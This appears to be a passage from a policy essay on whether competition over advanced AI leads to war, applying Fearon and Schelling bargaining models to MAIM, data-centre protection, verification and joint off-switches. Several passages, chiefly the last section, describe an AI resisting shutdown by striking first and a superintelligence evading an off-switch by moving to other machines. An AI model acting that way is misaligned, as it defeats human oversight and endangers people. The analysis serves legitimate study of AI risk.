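Hendrycks and colleagues do propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI research runs with full autonomy instead of AI assisting human researchers. Their example is 10,000 copies of a top-class AI researcher working around the clock. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. They also argue that a red line can deter without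 being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

Vague lines sometimes deter, but a line drawn at the point where AI no longer needs people may be hard to see even as a state crosses it. Outsiders could not check much of METR's evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and they would struggle just as much to tell when that point had been reached. A vague line about a power grid is less of a problem, because everyone would notice a blackout.

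The dispute over feasibility is partly about whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect a large project. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. They want states to agree not to protect their data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney accepts that computing power is concentrated today, but notes that a state could spread its training over many sites.

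Mazarr recommends the opposite policy, in which states hide, spread out and harden their AI systems. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the normal response to danger. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A version of Fearon's model shows when this fear would be justified. Suppose two equally strong states would each lose 0.2 in a war, and whichever attacks first has a 0.75 chance of winning. Each state will refrain from attacking only if peace gives it at least 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. If protective measures cut the first attacker's chance to 0.6, each state needs only 0.4, and peace becomes possible. Fearon doubts that leaders have ever faced the extreme version of this problem, even in 1914, but he thinks a smaller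 first-strike advantage can make other causes of war more dangerous.

Whether exposed data centres create such an advantage depends on what they are used for. During the Cold War, each side's cities were exposed, but many of the weapons it would use to retaliate were not. A data centre may be like a city, something valuable that a rival can threaten. It may also be like a missile silo, if its owner needs the AI inside to defend itself or to sabotage the other side in return. The more a military depends on AI, the stronger Mazarr's case for protecting that AI.

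Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence and would apply whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are right that the temptation to attack comes from the expected shift in power. But the advice to leave data centres exposed is part of MAIM, and it could add to that temptation.

Mazarr's proposal relies on the shift being gradual. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would give one country control of the rest. In place of threats, he wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. But a promise not to attack AI projects restrains the state that is falling behind and does nothing to restrain the leader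 later.

A later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, gives Mazarr some support. In it, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, but they may fight over a mountain pass, because losing it would change the odds suddenly. Computing power resembles the land, since whoever has more of it can build stronger AI, and enough of it to automate AI research could be like the pass. Without such a jump, the states in the model stay at peace, but the weaker one may still give up a great deal through a series of concessions that are each tolerable.

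### Making restraint believable

The leading side can try to reassure its rival by promising not to use its power or by limiting how much power it gains. Limits are easier to believe because they leave the leading side less able to break its word. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by restricting the sources of its own strength if this saves it from attack. European powers sometimes did something similar when they expanded, letting their rivals take territory as compensation.

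In the worked example, the rival attacks because it expects 0.3 from war now and at most 0.06 later. If limits on AI kept the leader's later chance of winning at or below 0.71, the rival could still keep 0.3 and would have no reason to attack. The leader could then become a good deal stronger without provoking a war, as long as its rival could check that it stayed within that limit.

How much checking is needed depends on what each side wants. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of a race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better to race whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* instead calls it a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected the other to. Each would prefer that both hold back, because a race could bring war or a loss of control over the AI.

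Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone is worth 3, a race between them is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If *t* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 4*t* and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). Restraint is better when *t* is above two thirds, so inspections would have to make each state fairly confident, but not certain, that the other is holding back. If racing alone were worth 5, a state would race however much it trusted the other, unless inspections could also catch cheating early enough to remove its advantage.

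*The Manhattan Trap* expects inspection to be practical because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That seems doubtful while companies develop the most advanced models as commercial products. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets to human inspectors. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, which one of them or its companies might have built. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* acknowledges that better information could also backfire if it revealed that a rival was further ahead than anyone had thought.

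Delaney suggests that the United States could also build the restraint into its AI models, with rules that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. Such an AI would refuse some of its own government's orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. But China would have to know that the rules had really shaped the models' behavior and that the United States had no other model without them. Delaney also doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself so much.

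Rivals could share control more directly through joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a way for several states to shut down a dangerous project. In Schelling's terms, the leader would be giving its rival a hostage. A rival that had lost its other means of retaliation could still hurt the leader by switching off the leader's AI. This would work only as long as the leader could not remove the switch or move its AI to other machines, and a superintelligence might be good at doing both.

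*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also proposes lie detection, but this would help less because the commitment problem exists even if nobody lies. Lie detection might prove that a president sincerely meant to keep a treaty, but the president could still change their mind or lose the next election.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more hopeful case in AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that advanced AI could design and build enough defences to make great powers safe from each other, while verification systems confirmed that the weapons were only defensive. Drexler draws on Jervis's two questions about when states can escape an arms race: whether defence has the advantage over attack, and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In Fearon's model, strong defences would keep *p* low and *c* high on both sides, so neither would have to rely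 on the other's promises.

Drexler gives mutual security a value of 95 to each side, dominating the other 100, and being dominated −100. If both sides seek dominance, each faces a gamble between those extremes. On these figures, a state would gain 5 by cheating undetected. But if detection led to a race worth 0 on average, a chance of detection above 5 percent would make cheating a bad bet. This conclusion assumes, as Drexler does, that AI will create so much wealth that domination adds little to it. He admits that the figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land.

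He also calls for "coercive cooperation", meaning pressure on governments that are slow to see the benefits. Following Schelling, he prefers warnings to threats. In a warning, a state says what it would do anyway in its own interest, such as continuing to arm if its rival refused mutual security, so a warning is easier to believe than a threat to do something that would harm the state making it.

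The hardest part of the proposal is telling defensive measures from offensive ones. A missile shield would protect a state, but it would also make it easier for that state to launch a disarming strike. Decoys and covered roads for missile trucks, and submarines that are harder to find, protect a state's ability to retaliate without weakening any other state's. States could reach mutual security more easily if they built more of these and limited their missile shields.

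### Bargaining with an AI that acts for itself

The same logic could apply between people and an AI pursuing its own goals. Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have different goals. If people expect such systems to keep improving, they cannot rely on a bargain made today, so they have a reason to shut the systems down early. The AI can foresee this and may strike first. A compromise such as an off-switch or a limit on self-improvement is hard to agree on because it is itself a concession of power. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, which would limit power itself rather than rely on a promise about its use. An AI's commitments might be easier to verify than a government's if people learned to inspect its reasoning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists tools for such inspection among the ways AI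 systems might make their commitments verifiable. Goldstein does not extend the argument to AI that is vastly stronger than people. He compares such an AI to a person stepping on an anthill, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting.
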